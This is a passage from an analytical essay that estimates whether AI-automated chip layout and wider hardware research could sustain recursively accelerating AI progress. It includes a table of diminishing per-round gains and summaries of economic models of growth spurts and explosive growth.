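For floorplanning, k is only about 0.003. In the earlier example of random search on the Ariane processor, going from 1,000 layouts to 10,000 improved the best one by about 0.6 standard deviations, or about 1.2% in clock speed. That would raise compute per dollar by 0.6% if the clock limits half of the running time. If a tenfold increase in computation yields 0.6%, a 1% increase yields about 0.003%. Learning from past designs could make k larger, but it would have to become several hundred times as large to reach 1.

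Even then, the limit on layout quality would end the acceleration. The table starts with a gain of 0.5% and adds up the gains without compounding. The last column assumes that layouts can raise compute per dollar by at most 1.5% in total, about the gain calculated earlier for removing 17% of the wire.

| Round | k = 0.003 | k = 0.6 | k = 1.2, no limit | k = 1.2, limit of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
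| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.72% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 0.11% | 0.86% | 0.00% |
| Total | 0.50% | 1.09% | 2.68% | 1.50% |

In the last column, the gains grow for one round and then run out. If the limit were 21%, as in Kokotajlo's series, they would grow for 12 rounds before running out, which would take 24 years at two years per round.

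Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such an episode a growth spurt. In their example, low-level software already reaches 50% of a chip's peak speed, so AI may improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two. They add that a spurt can also end when AI speeds up only one of two necessary steps in a process, because the other step eventually takes up nearly all the time. When verification takes half of a design schedule, making everything else instantaneous would only double the speed of design.

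### What wider automation would need

For automated chip design to sustain acceleration, AI would have to improve something with much more room for improvement than layout. Architecture and manufacturing technology are better candidates. The r of about 4 refers to research on everything from circuits to factory equipment. AI would also have to do nearly all of that research, including verification and experiments, or people would still limit the pace.

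Under Cunningham and colleagues' general condition for the software loop, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The numbers measure how much progress results from extra research, how much research gains from better AI, and how much AI gains from better algorithms. Each is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. They roughly estimate that meeting the condition would require a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising lately. They hold the supply of computing power fixed, so the estimate leaves out any help from better chips.

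A chip loop can contribute to acceleration even if it doesn't exceed the threshold alone. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add the r values of the loops, so a software loop with r slightly below 1 could accelerate with a modest contribution from hardware. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, hardware and software research together determine how much useful computation investors can buy. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere led to explosive growth within six years. Part of the feedback in that model comes from higher economic output, which pays for more research. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it shows how partial automation of chip design could matter even if it achieved little alone.

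The delay between rounds of improvement determines how quickly gains could compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay separately from the strength of the feedback and from the growing difficulty of further progress. Suppose each round's gain is 1.2 times the last, so that gains double after about four rounds. With three-month rounds, as in software, doubling takes about 11 months. If a chip takes a year to design and a year to produce, doubling takes more than seven years. Reducing the design time to zero would halve that to just under four years, and any further speedup would have to come from faster production.
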